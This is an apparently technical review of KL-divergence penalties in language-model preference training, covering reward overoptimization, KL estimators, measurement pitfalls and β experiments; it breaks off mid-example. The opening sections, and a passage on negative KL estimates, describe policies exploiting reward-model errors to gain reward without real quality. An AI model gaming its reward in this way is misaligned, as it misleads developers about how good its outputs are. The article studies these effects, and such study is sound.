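Suppose a response's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy raises that probability to 10/t for one chosen threshold t. With a threshold of 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, which adds about 15 to the average reward at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of one million, the average reward rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the tail is exponential instead, with probability e^−t, a gain of about 10 requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats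 however high the threshold.

True quality need not rise with reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can barely raise average quality. The high reward then comes from the reward model's errors.

This does not contradict the bound R/β, which requires a finite range of rewards. For a heavy-tailed reward, the normalizing sum Z(x) is infinite for every β and the penalized objective has no maximum. A real language model's rewards are bounded, so the practical relevance of this result depends on whether they look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

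Rewards were mostly not heavy-tailed in the two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined. The Starling model's rewards for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed, as were a smaller Pythia model's rewards for random tokens. The result was ambiguous only for Starling's rewards for random tokens. Because sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that scored very high. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference and would gain only about 0.02 in reward.

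The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse ones. A developer can also remove the heavy tail by clipping the rewards, but this would distort a task whose true rewards are heavy-tailed, such as trading stocks. Even where rewards are heavy-tailed, these policies are only one of many families with high scores, and training may not find them.

However, overoptimization occurs even with light-tailed reward models. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher quality if quality is unbounded and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. But they expect real errors to depend on quality, and they suggest this dependence as one reason for the overoptimization.

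### In defence of KL

The problem may be overconfident reward estimates rather than KL. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) keep the ordinary KL penalty but subtract from each estimated reward an allowance for its uncertainty. They prove that the training data then need to cover only the optimal policy, as in the theorem for χPO, and they extend the result to preference pairs. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) also describes this kind of coverage as necessary and sufficient. PEPO fits the same pattern, since its policy maximizes a KL-penalized objective whose reward is the most pessimistic estimate in the ensemble.

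But covering the KL optimum can itself require many samples. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples that grows in proportion to the optimum's largest density ratio. That ratio can be as high as exp(R/β), the figure of 22,000 to which Huang and colleagues object. With a chi-squared penalty, Zhao and colleagues need neither pessimism nor coverage, though they then measure success by an objective that includes the penalty.

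The choice between KL and chi-squared hardly matters when the policy moves only a little. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds that KL is strictly worse than chi-squared in the worst case, but that the gap is well controlled if the available policies cannot move far from the reference. For example, raising a response's probability from 50% to 60% gives a KL divergence of 0.0201, while half the chi-squared divergence is 0.0200. The two measures differ much more when training makes rare responses common.

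KL also does better than some alternatives. A finite KL limit keeps outcomes that are impossible under the reference policy impossible, and a limit of 10 nats keeps an outcome with a reference probability of e^−1000 to about 1%. Total variation distance, which adds up absolute changes in probability, treats raising an impossible outcome to 1% the same as raising a 50% outcome to 51%. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only the actions that are best for the flawed reward gain probability, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

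Finally, a penalty that blocks rare errors also blocks rare correct answers. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. The KL optimum is right 96% of the time, but adding the chi-squared term reduces this to 0.9%. Getting back to 96% would require lowering β to about 0.001, which would make the allowance for reward error, proportional to ε/β, a hundred times larger. A developer who trusts the reward, for instance because a program can check the answers, has good reason to prefer KL. With a reward learned from a few thousand comparisons, the same thousandfold increase in probability could just as easily go to a response that the reward model has misjudged.

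## How the divergence is measured

Researchers have to measure a trained model's KL divergence to test any of these bounds. Two correct measurements of the same model can differ by a factor of 100 because one is in nats per token and the other is in nats per response.

### Nats per token and nats per response

Because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, its log density ratio is a sum:

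log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ),

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the corresponding rule for averages: the KL divergence of whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences between next-token distributions.

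If responses are 100 tokens long and the divergence averages 0.5 nats per token, it is 50 nats per response. The bound R/β applies to whole responses, and with R = 1 and β = 0.1 it is 10 nats. The policy's divergence is therefore five times the bound, but a reader who took 0.5 for a per-response figure would think it was well within the bound. With 10-token responses, the same 0.5 nats per token would be 5 nats per response, which is within the bound. Per-token and per-response figures from different papers can be compared only if the papers also give response lengths.

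KL divergence is measured both per response and per token. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training tool, adds up the per-token values over each response before multiplying by β. *KDRL* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of a stronger model, divides the total over all sampled responses by the total number of tokens. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* advises keeping the KL divergence between 0 and 10. For the 32-token responses in its sample settings, the upper limit would be 10 nats per response if that range is per response, and 320 if it is per token.

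Per-token averages can also differ depending on how they are computed. If one response has 10 tokens and another has 190, each with a total log-ratio of 10 nats, dividing the combined total by all 200 tokens gives 0.1 nats per token. Averaging within each response first gives 0.53, because the short response then counts as much as the long one. Only the first figure gives the correct 10 nats per response when multiplied by the mean length of 100 tokens.

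### Four ways to estimate KL from samples

Let r = π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x), the inverse of the density ratio, for a response y sampled from the policy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators, each averaged over the samples:

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½ (log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

The plain Monte Carlo estimator, k1, is the log density ratio itself. It is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over repeated samples is the true value. k3 adds the term r − 1 to k1. This term averages zero because r averages 1 over the policy's responses, so k3 is also unbiased. k3 is never negative, since log r never exceeds r − 1. k2 is never negative either, but it is biased.

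The earlier two-response example shows how k1 can go wrong. The reference gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the policy gives them 0.5 each, and the true divergence is 0.51 nats. The value of k1 is −0.59 for A and 1.61 for B. If four samples happen to be A, A, A and B, the estimate is

( 3 · (−0.59) + 1.61 ) / 4 = −0.04 nats.

A KL divergence can't be negative, but this estimate is negative whenever four samples contain at most one B, which happens 31% of the time. On the same four samples, k3 gives 0.36 and k2 gives 0.45. With unlimited samples, k3 would converge to the correct value, 0.51, and k2 to 0.73.

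Schulman measured the errors using two normal distributions, first close together and then further apart. The first two rows below are Schulman's, and the third extends the same example to 10 nats. The spread is the standard deviation of a single sample's estimate divided by the true KL divergence.

| True KL (nats) | Bias of k2 | Spread of k1 | Spread of k2 | Spread of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
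| 0.005 | 0.2% | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2 | 1.73 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 500% | 0.45 | 4.7 | 2,200 |

Schulman concluded from the first two rows that k3 appears to be strictly better than k2. In those rows k3 is also better than k1. But for a true divergence of K, the variance in this example is e^(2K) − 1 − 2K for k3 and 2K for k1, so k1 becomes the better estimator above about 0.63 nats. k3 gets worse because of the variance of r, which equals the chi-squared divergence with the two policies exchanged. The same problem arises in *PosteriorBench* (2026) when estimating the probability of an event from samples, where the error also depends on a chi-squared divergence.

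Applying k3 to each token and summing the results avoids much of the trouble. If the 10 nats came from 100 independent tokens of 0.1 nats each, the spread of the summed k3 would be 0.15, a third of k1's. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes this token-level version as the common one in reinforcement learning for language models.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model that DPO had trained to write positive film reviews. The test used 512 prompts, with 4,000 responses to each. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and whole-response k3 gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The k3 estimates varied so much because the reference model often wrote negative reviews and the trained policy almost never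 did, so r was very large whenever a negative review appeared.

In theory k3 should also have averaged 6.76. The two estimators differ only by the average of r − 1, so r must have averaged about 0.52 in the samples instead of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in computing r. The same shortfall would occur if the sample contained too few of the rare negative reviews.

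Their own estimator uses *Rao–Blackwellization*, a standard way of reducing variance by replacing a sampled quantity with its exact average where possible. It samples a response as before, but at each position it computes the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions:

RB = Σ_t Σ_v π(v | x, y_<t) · log( π(v | x, y_<t) / π_ref(v | x, y_<t) ),

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. This estimator is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is at most that of k1. In the GPT-2 test it cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, which halves the number of samples needed for a given precision. The remaining error comes from which partial responses the policy happens to sample.

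The models already compute all these next-token probabilities, but storing them for a large vocabulary takes memory. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) computes the sum exactly for a chosen set of tokens, usually the most probable ones, and estimates the rest from a single sampled token. Weighting that token by the inverse of its chance of being sampled keeps the total unbiased.

### An estimate used as a penalty

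The bound for online training assumes that the developer penalizes the actual KL divergence, but an unbiased estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee this. Changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces it. Tang and Munos point out that automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate captures only the first effect. On average, the resulting gradient is zero for k1, so adding k1 to the loss imposes no penalty. It is the gradient of the forward KL for k3 and the correct gradient for k2, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence.

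Those results apply when a response is treated as a single unit. A loss that sums token-level estimates also leaves out each token's effect on later tokens. Tang and Munos show that, in this case, token-level k3 doesn't follow the gradient of either KL divergence between distributions over whole responses.

Shah and colleagues compared these choices by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Subtracting k1 from the reward, which gives the correct gradient, led to stable training and better models. Adding k1 to the loss caused instability in some runs, and using k3 in the reward led to collapse. Using k3 in the loss, as GRPO does, was stable despite the biased gradient. However, k3 can be less stable when computed over the whole response. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), it produced rare but extreme spikes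 that derailed training, while k2 stayed smooth.

The description "a KL penalty with β = 0.1" therefore doesn't specify a run's objective. If a policy trained with k3 in the loss ends up more than R/β from its reference, this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the training had a different optimum.

### Sampling settings and scoring software

All four estimators assume that responses are sampled from the same distribution that supplies the probabilities. Suppose there are two possible responses, and the policy gives A a probability of 0.6 while the reference gives it 0.9, so the true divergence is 0.31 nats. If the developer always takes the most probable response, every sample is A and k1 is −0.41 however many samples there are. Hugging Face's FAQ warns that smaller changes to sampling can also produce negative values, such as sampling only from the k most probable tokens or forbidding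 the model to stop before a minimum length. During reinforcement learning the policy can exploit the error, since a negative KL estimate adds to its reward.

Temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities, changes the divergence even when developers apply it consistently. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 against an even split, this raises the KL divergence from 0.51 to 1.52 nats. The DPO and IPO formulas use the policy at temperature 1, so a test of their bounds should too.

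Part of the measured divergence may also come from the software if one program scores the policy and another scores the reference. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the program that generates responses with the one that computes gradients, using identical weights for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two programs gave different token probabilities, and the ratios between those probabilities were especially erratic for improbable tokens.

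### What a single figure can hide

Researchers usually report the average KL divergence over a set of prompts. Suppose 250 prompts have a divergence of 1 nat and six have a divergence of 100 nats. The average is 3.3 nats, which is below a bound of 10, but the divergence on six prompts is ten times the bound. If the bound is the same for every prompt, an average above it proves that at least one prompt exceeds it.

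Measuring the divergence on individual prompts takes more samples than measuring the average across prompts. Kruzhilov draws eight responses to each of 256 validation prompts. If the GPT-2 figure of 0.16 is the standard deviation of an average over 512 prompts, a single response's log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats. With that much variation, Kruzhilov's 2,048 responses would give the average over those prompts to within about 0.08 nats, but eight responses would give one prompt's divergence only to within about 1.3 nats.

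Another common shortcut is to use log-ratios from the preference dataset, which DPO computes at every step, but these do not measure the KL divergence. In the earlier example, where the policy halves the probabilities of A and B and moves the rest to the unseen response C, the true divergence is 24.3 nats. On the dataset's responses, k1 gives −0.69 nats and k3 gives 0.31. k3 is riskier here because a small positive number looks plausible. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, the result on tokens not sampled from the policy is still nonnegative but estimates neither KL divergence.

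Sampling from the policy can still miss rare responses with very large log-ratios. Suppose one response in 1,000 gets stuck in 1,000 tokens of repetition, each adding 0.5 nats. Its log-ratio is 500 nats, so this failure contributes 0.5 nats to the KL divergence. A test with 256 samples will miss it 77% of the time. If it appears once, it will raise the estimate by about 2 nats. If it doesn't appear, the standard error won't reflect it either, because the standard error is computed from the same sample.

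Other distances have a similar problem. *Sample What You Say* constructs a distribution with a tenth of its probability spread over outcomes too rare to appear reliably in the sample. In total variation distance, samples from this distribution are on average 0.106 away from it, while samples from a version without the rare outcomes are only 0.1 away, so the version missing those outcomes appears closer to the original.

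### Reporting a testable result

Authors use the names of the KL directions differently, so the name alone doesn't show which one was measured. Kruzhilov calls an average over the policy's own responses "forward KL", while Lambert calls the same quantity "reverse KL". Kruzhilov also gives the formula, which makes the direction clear, and reports the result both per response and per token. To test R/β, a study needs to supply the following.

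| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Direction | The formula, and which policy generated the responses |
| Unit | Nats per response, plus the averaging method for any per-token figure |
| Prompts | Their source and number, and how the divergence varies among them |
| Sampling temperature | Its value, along with any limits on which tokens the model can choose |
| Response length | The mean, the maximum allowed, and how many responses reached it |
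| Sample count | Responses per prompt, the estimator, and its standard error |
| β | Its value and the exact loss, since papers scale β differently |
| Reward range | R for each prompt, or the preference odds used to infer it |

Cutting responses off at a maximum length can only lower the total divergence, because every position adds zero or more. Kruzhilov, for example, caps the prompt and response together at 1,536 tokens. When responses are cut off, a measured value below the bound may not show that the full responses satisfy it, but a value clearly above the bound is still a violation.

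The reward range is the hardest item to supply for DPO. Without it, a large divergence could mean either that training has gone past the optimum or that the rewards span a wider range than the researchers assumed. At β = 0.1, a measured divergence of 50 nats would exceed the earlier bound for preferences of 99 to 1 (46 nats) but not the one for 999 to 1 (69 nats).

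## Whether β sets how far training moves the policy

The bound R/β rises as β falls, so developers usually lower β when they want a policy to move further from its reference. Kruzhilov tested whether this works by training one model at fourteen values of β with the same learning rate and number of steps. As β fell from 0.3 to 0.0025, the policy moved further each time. Below 0.0025 it moved less and less, and at β = 0.0005 it barely left the reference.

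### Fourteen values of β

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on 36,299 pairs from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. Each run made six passes over the data with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each trained weight by the learning rate times its gradient. The runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows eight of the fourteen runs, with margins averaged over validation pairs.

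| β | KL (nats per token) | β × KL | Mean margin Δ | βΔ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.042 | 0.00002 | 16 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 0.353 | 0.0004 | 28 | 0.03 |
| 0.002 | 0.833 | 0.0017 | 122 | 0.24 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.540 | 0.0054 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.290 | 0.0058 | 45 | 0.91 |
| 0.075 | 0.066 | 0.0049 | 22 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.0029 | 12 | 3.7 |

At the optimum, βΔ equals the pair's reward difference, which does not depend on β. If every run had reached the optimum, βΔ (last column) would therefore be the same in every row. It rises from 0.008 to 3.7, so few of these runs can have ended near the policy that R/β describes.

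If the distance followed R/β, β times the KL divergence would be constant. It is nearly constant between β = 0.0075 and β = 0.075, ranging from 0.0049 to 0.0058, so halving β in that range roughly doubled the distance. These β values overlap the usual settings for DPO, which Kruzhilov puts at 0.01 to 0.2. The relationship does not hold at smaller values of β. The runs with β = 0.001 and β = 0.02 ended at similar distances, 0.35 and 0.29 nats per token, although their bounds differ by a factor of 20.

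The runs do not contradict the bound. For a 500-token response, the largest product in the table would be 2.9 nats. This is within the R/β bound if raters prefer the best response to the worst at least 95% of the time.

### Why the distance rises and then falls

The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is

−β · σ(−βΔ).

β has two effects here. Inside σ, it determines how soon the gradient fades as the margin grows, which is its role in the theory. As the factor in front of σ, it scales every SGD step. When training starts, Δ = 0 and the gradient has size β/2, so halving β shrinks the first step exactly as much as halving the learning rate would. In Kruzhilov's logs, the size of the first gradient divided by β stays constant to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of β.

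Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops once the size of this derivative drops below a tolerance τ. The tolerance stands for everything that ends progress in practice: noise in the updates, a shrinking learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

Δ_stop = log(β/τ − 1) / β.

Δ_stop is positive only if β is greater than 2τ. For smaller β, which Kruzhilov calls the dead zone, the gradient is below the tolerance from the first step. As β increases past 2τ, Δ_stop rises to a peak and then falls. Setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v, where v = β/τ − 1. The solution is v ≈ 3.59, so the peak is at β ≈ 4.6τ, where Δ_stop ≈ 0.28/τ. For much larger β, Δ_stop falls roughly as log(β/τ)/β.

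The measured margin and KL divergence both peak between β = 0.0025 and β = 0.003, which implies that τ is about 0.0006 and the dead zone ends at about 0.0012. Fitting the formula to the whole curve gives nearly the same τ, 0.00064, but this is a weak check because both estimates come from the same runs. The formula matches the curve's shape but overestimates its height. At β = 0.0025 it predicts a margin of 429, while the measured average is 152, and Kruzhilov multiplies the entire curve by 0.35 to make it fit.

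For IPO, how β affects the step size depends on how one writes the loss. The original form, (Δ − 1/(2β))², starts with a gradient of −1/β, so a smaller β makes the first steps larger. The form that Tang and colleagues use, (βΔ − 1)², starts with a gradient of −2β, so a smaller β makes the first steps smaller, as in DPO.

### A dead zone or a short run

At β = 0.001, inside the supposed dead zone, the policy still moved 0.35 nats per token. The earlier formula for gradient descent on the margin suggests why. After training for a time s, the margin satisfies e^(βΔ) + βΔ = 1 + β²s, and while βΔ is small this reduces to

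Δ ≈ βs/2.

For a network, s is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, multiplied by the squared length of the margin's gradient with respect to the weights. Kruzhilov gives a sum of 0.908 and a gradient length of about 250 for these runs, so s is about 57,000. The predicted margins are then 14 at β = 0.0005 and 28 at β = 0.001, and the measured averages are 16 and 28.

These two runs were therefore still moving when training ended, about as fast as their small gradients allowed. The prediction fails at β = 0.002, where the predicted margin is 55 and the measured margin is 122, partly because the margin becomes more sensitive to the weights once the policy starts to move.

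For a fixed s, the full formula also rises and then falls as β grows, peaking where βΔ = 2. A limited amount of training can therefore produce a peak without any threshold, although with s = 57,000 the peak would be at β = 0.012, about four times too high. If this explanation is right, the β that moves a policy furthest depends on the length of the run, and quadrupling the number of steps would halve that β.

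To fix this, Kruzhilov divides the loss by β. The minimum stays in the same place, but the gradient becomes −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −½ for every β. The stopping margin becomes log((1 − τ)/τ)/β, which always falls as β grows. With SGD, this is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by β. Kruzhilov confirmed this with eight pairs of runs at β = 0.01, with learning rates set to compensate for the difference. The two losses gave length-corrected win rates of 54.7% and 55.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a gap well within the variation between seeds.

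### What the Adam optimizer hides

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative of it, not with SGD. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient:

step = −η · m / (√v + ε).

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. The constant ε prevents division by zero and is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. Multiplying the loss by β multiplies m and √v by the same factor, so β cancels as long as √v is much larger than ε.

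Kruzhilov estimates how small β must be for the cancellation to fail. At the start of training, Adam takes half its normal step at a β of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, and about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data. Both thresholds drop as the gradients grow. Runs on UltraFeedback with AdamW, a common version of Adam, fit the estimate. Policies trained with β of 10⁻⁶ or less stayed close to the reference, while the policy trained with β = 0.001 clearly learned.

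These thresholds are at least about a thousand times smaller than any usual setting, so a developer who uses Adam is unlikely to encounter the dead zone. Above the thresholds, a smaller β means more movement. In AdamW runs on HelpSteer3 with the loss divided by β, the policy changed faster at β = 0.002 than at β = 0.015. Dividing the loss by β makes almost no difference to Adam at these values, so ordinary DPO should behave the same way.

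All of Kruzhilov's experiments used LoRA on models with up to about four billion parameters. The peaks may be elsewhere for larger models or full fine-tuning, since their position depends on how sensitive the margin is to the weights.

### Equal losses, unequal distances

The value of the DPO loss predicts distance even less well than β does. The loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product, so a policy with β = 0.01 and a margin of 100 has the same loss as one with β = 0.02 and a margin of 50. Kruzhilov produced such pairs of runs by lowering the learning rate in proportion to each increase in β. The table shows each pair after six passes over the data.

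| Data and model | β | Validation loss | KL (nats per token) | Ratio of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.521 and 0.522 | 0.814 and 0.278 | 2.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.583 and 0.585 | 0.085 and 0.008 | 10 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.662 and 0.659 | 0.721 and 0.116 | 6.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.661 and 0.659 | 4.06 and 1.33 | 3.1 |

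The first row is the most reliable because it averages four seeds. Those two runs showed no difference in validation loss, but their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 48.6% and 62.4%. The policy that had moved further had the lower win rate.

The other rows come from single seeds. In the HelpSteer3 pair, the smaller divergence is close to the measurement noise. The estimate for that run was negative after the first pass (−0.003 nats per token), so the ratio of ten is only approximate. In the HH-RLHF pair, the validation losses differed by as much as 0.03 early on and converged only at the end.

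Both β and the learning rate differ within each pair, so the ratios do not isolate the effect of either. The divergence also depends on the length of training. On UltraFeedback with β = 0.01, it was 0.47 nats per token after half a pass through the data and 0.81 after six passes.

### What the training pairs reveal about KL

Tang and colleagues had already compared the KL divergence with the squared margin on the training pairs, which offline losses restrain near the start of training. In their summarization runs with T5 models, a large β kept the policy near the reference, in the region where the KL divergence and the squared margin move together, while a small β let the policy leave that region.

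Where the two did move together, half the average squared margin ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 32. Both varied by a factor of about 100, and the KL divergence was roughly ten times as large at each end. Tang and colleagues describe the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic, which is true of its absolute range but not of its proportional change.

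For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the log density ratio over the policy's own responses. If the training pairs were typical of those responses, the KL divergence would be about half the other quantity, but it was ten times as large. The policies probably changed much more on their own summaries than on those in the training data.

In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained policies for 20,000 steps at values of β from 0.01 to 100 and plotted the median KL divergence of each run. Larger values of β generally kept the policy closer to the reference. The choice of loss made little difference at small β, but at large β the squared loss kept the policy closest, followed by the hinge loss and then the logistic loss. They used the Adafactor optimizer, which, like Adam, rescales steps by the size of the gradient, so the absence of a dead zone is consistent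 with Kruzhilov's analysis of Adam.

During training, however, each policy passed through a range of KL values, and the ranges for neighbouring values of β overlapped. A developer could therefore reach the same KL divergence with several values of β by stopping training at different times.

### Adding a KL penalty to DPO

Developers who want to control the distance directly can penalize it. HyPO, the method that Song and colleagues propose, minimizes

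L_DPO + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, HyPO generates two responses per prompt with the current policy and uses their log density ratios to estimate the gradient of the KL divergence. These responses don't need labels, so HyPO doesn't need a reward model.

Song and colleagues prove that RLHF keeps the KL divergence to at most 2R′/β, and ideally they would consider only policies within that limit. But R′ comes from a reward model, which DPO doesn't have, so they tune λ instead. HyPO reduces the divergence but doesn't guarantee any particular limit.

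One experiment compared DPO and HyPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using two sizes of the Pythia model, β = 0.05 and one pass over 92,900 preference pairs. With 1.4 billion parameters, the KL divergence averaged 44.9 nats per response for DPO and 27.1 for HyPO over three seeds. With 2.8 billion, it averaged 69.0 for DPO and 49.0 for HyPO. HyPO's reductions were much larger than the variation between seeds, which had standard deviations of about 1 to 4 nats. With GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO's summaries also beat the human reference summaries more often than DPO's did.

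The penalty coefficient λ was 0.0001, so 45 nats of divergence added only 0.0045 to a loss that starts at 0.69. But DPO's gradient is also small, because it is initially scaled by β/2, or 0.025. The penalty's gradient grows with the log density ratios, so its effect relative to DPO's increases as the policy moves away from the reference.

The two DPO runs used the same β, learning rate and data, but the larger model ended up 54% further from its reference. A divergence of 69 nats at β = 0.05 satisfies the bound of R/β only if R is at least 3.4, which means that raters prefer the best summary to the worst at least 97% of the time. That is quite plausible, so the run gives no reason to doubt the bound. However, the bound doesn't predict the difference between the two models.

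When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes, HyPO again stayed closer to the reference than DPO did. But HyPO was slower, taking four to five hours for one pass over the summarization data, compared with one to two for DPO. For an eight-billion-parameter chat model, HyPO took 18 hours and DPO took 3.

### Clipping the change in each batch

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, try to limit the distance without generating responses from the policy. They borrow a technique from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Their method, P²O, saves a snapshot of the policy, π_old, before each batch and then takes several steps on that batch. For each response it computes the ratio

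ρ = π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x)

and multiplies the response's implicit reward by it. It also computes a second version of the margin in which it clips the ratios to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and it trains on whichever version is smaller. A separate term penalizes KL divergence from the reference.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the ratios stay within this range, then

KL(π_θ ‖ π_old) ≤ ε²/(1 − ε) + a term of order ε³.

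With their setting of ε = 0.15, the main term is 0.026 nats. However, this is the distance from the latest snapshot, which the method replaces for every batch. Even if every ratio stays within range, a response's log density ratio relative to the reference can grow by ln 1.15, or 0.14, per batch. The experiments made two passes over 400 pairs in batches of eight, so it could grow by up to 14 nats over the 100 batches. With 100,000 pairs and the same batch size and number of passes, it could grow by about 3,500.

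The theorem's proof also has a gap. The theorem assumes that the ratios stay within range only for responses in the dataset, but the KL divergence averages over responses from the policy. In the earlier example, the unseen response C has a probability of e^−50. Multiplying the probabilities of A and B by 0.85 keeps both ratios within range but raises C's probability to 0.15. The KL divergence from the snapshot is then 7.1 nats, about 270 times the stated limit.

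Clipping does not keep the ratios within range either. In PPO, the ratio multiplies a fixed estimate of how good the response is, so clipping the ratio removes the gradient. In P²O, it multiplies an implicit reward that depends on the policy, so the clipped term still has a gradient. For a chosen response whose ratio is above the range, that gradient is 1.15 times DPO's. Liu and colleagues' formula includes this factor, although they treat the gradient as zero in their discussion. In their tests on GPT-2 (about 120 million parameters), the KL divergence was about 0.8 nats per token with three steps per batch and more than 60 with five.

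In the main comparison on GPT-2, P²O reached a divergence of 0.87 nats per token and DPO reached 1.13. Removing the clipping from P²O raised its divergence to about 61, and Liu and colleagues conclude that clipping is the essential stabilizer. But DPO stayed near 1 without clipping, so clipping seems to correct an instability that P²O creates by multiplying the implicit rewards by the ratios. Raising the coefficient of the explicit KL penalty from 0 to 0.1 cut the divergence from about 1.0 to 0.3 nats per token. Accuracy on preferences hardly changed, although 100 test pairs were too few to detect a small loss.

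With P²O, raising β from 0.05 to 0.5 increased the KL divergence from 0.8 to 1.2 nats per token, though one would expect a decrease from the bound. The penalty is a likely reason, because β multiplies the preference part of the gradient but not the penalty's part, and Adam rescales only their sum. A larger β therefore makes the penalty relatively weaker. The same should happen in HyPO if a developer raises β and leaves λ unchanged.

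### The same β in different studies

Ordinary DPO runs with the same β can end up at very different distances from their references.

| Run | β | Learning rate and optimizer | Passes | KL (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruzhilov, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁴, SGD | 6 | 0.085 |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia 1.4B | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁶, AdamW | 1 | at least 0.85 |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia 2.8B | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁶, AdamW | 1 | at least 1.30 |
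| Kruzhilov, Qwen3-4B | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁴, SGD | 6 | 0.019 |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵, AdamW | 2 | 1.13 |

The figures for Song and colleagues are minimums because they were calculated by dividing the divergence per response by 53 tokens, the maximum length of a summary. At β = 0.05 the distances differ by a factor of 10 to 15 or more, and at β = 0.2 by a factor of about 60. Part of the gap at β = 0.2 may come from how divergence was measured, since Liu and colleagues do not specify whether they averaged over the policy's own responses or those in the dataset.

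The runs also differ in model, data, optimizer and the number of weights they train, so no single setting explains the gaps. The learning rates are not directly comparable, because the size of the gradient affects the size of an SGD step but not of an Adam step. A β copied from another recipe therefore gives little idea of how far a policy will move unless the model, optimizer, learning rate and length of training are also similar.

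## Where the probability goes during training

A policy can have the same KL divergence whether it has moved towards the chosen responses or away from them. The DPO loss can also fall in either case, because the margin grows whenever the rejected response loses probability faster than the chosen one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Other responses must then gain probability, and they call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen ones and catastrophic if they are much worse.

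### A chosen answer that loses to a third one

Suppose a policy can answer a question with No, Never or Yes, and the only preference pair has No chosen over Never. The policy has one adjustable weight, which shifts probability along a scale from negative to positive, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at 1. Raising the weight by w multiplies each answer's probability by e^(w × position), before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. No is one unit above Never, so the margin Δ equals w. Yes is two units above No, so its log-odds against No grow twice as fast as the margin.

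| Margin Δ | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.76 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 0.96 | 2.71 |

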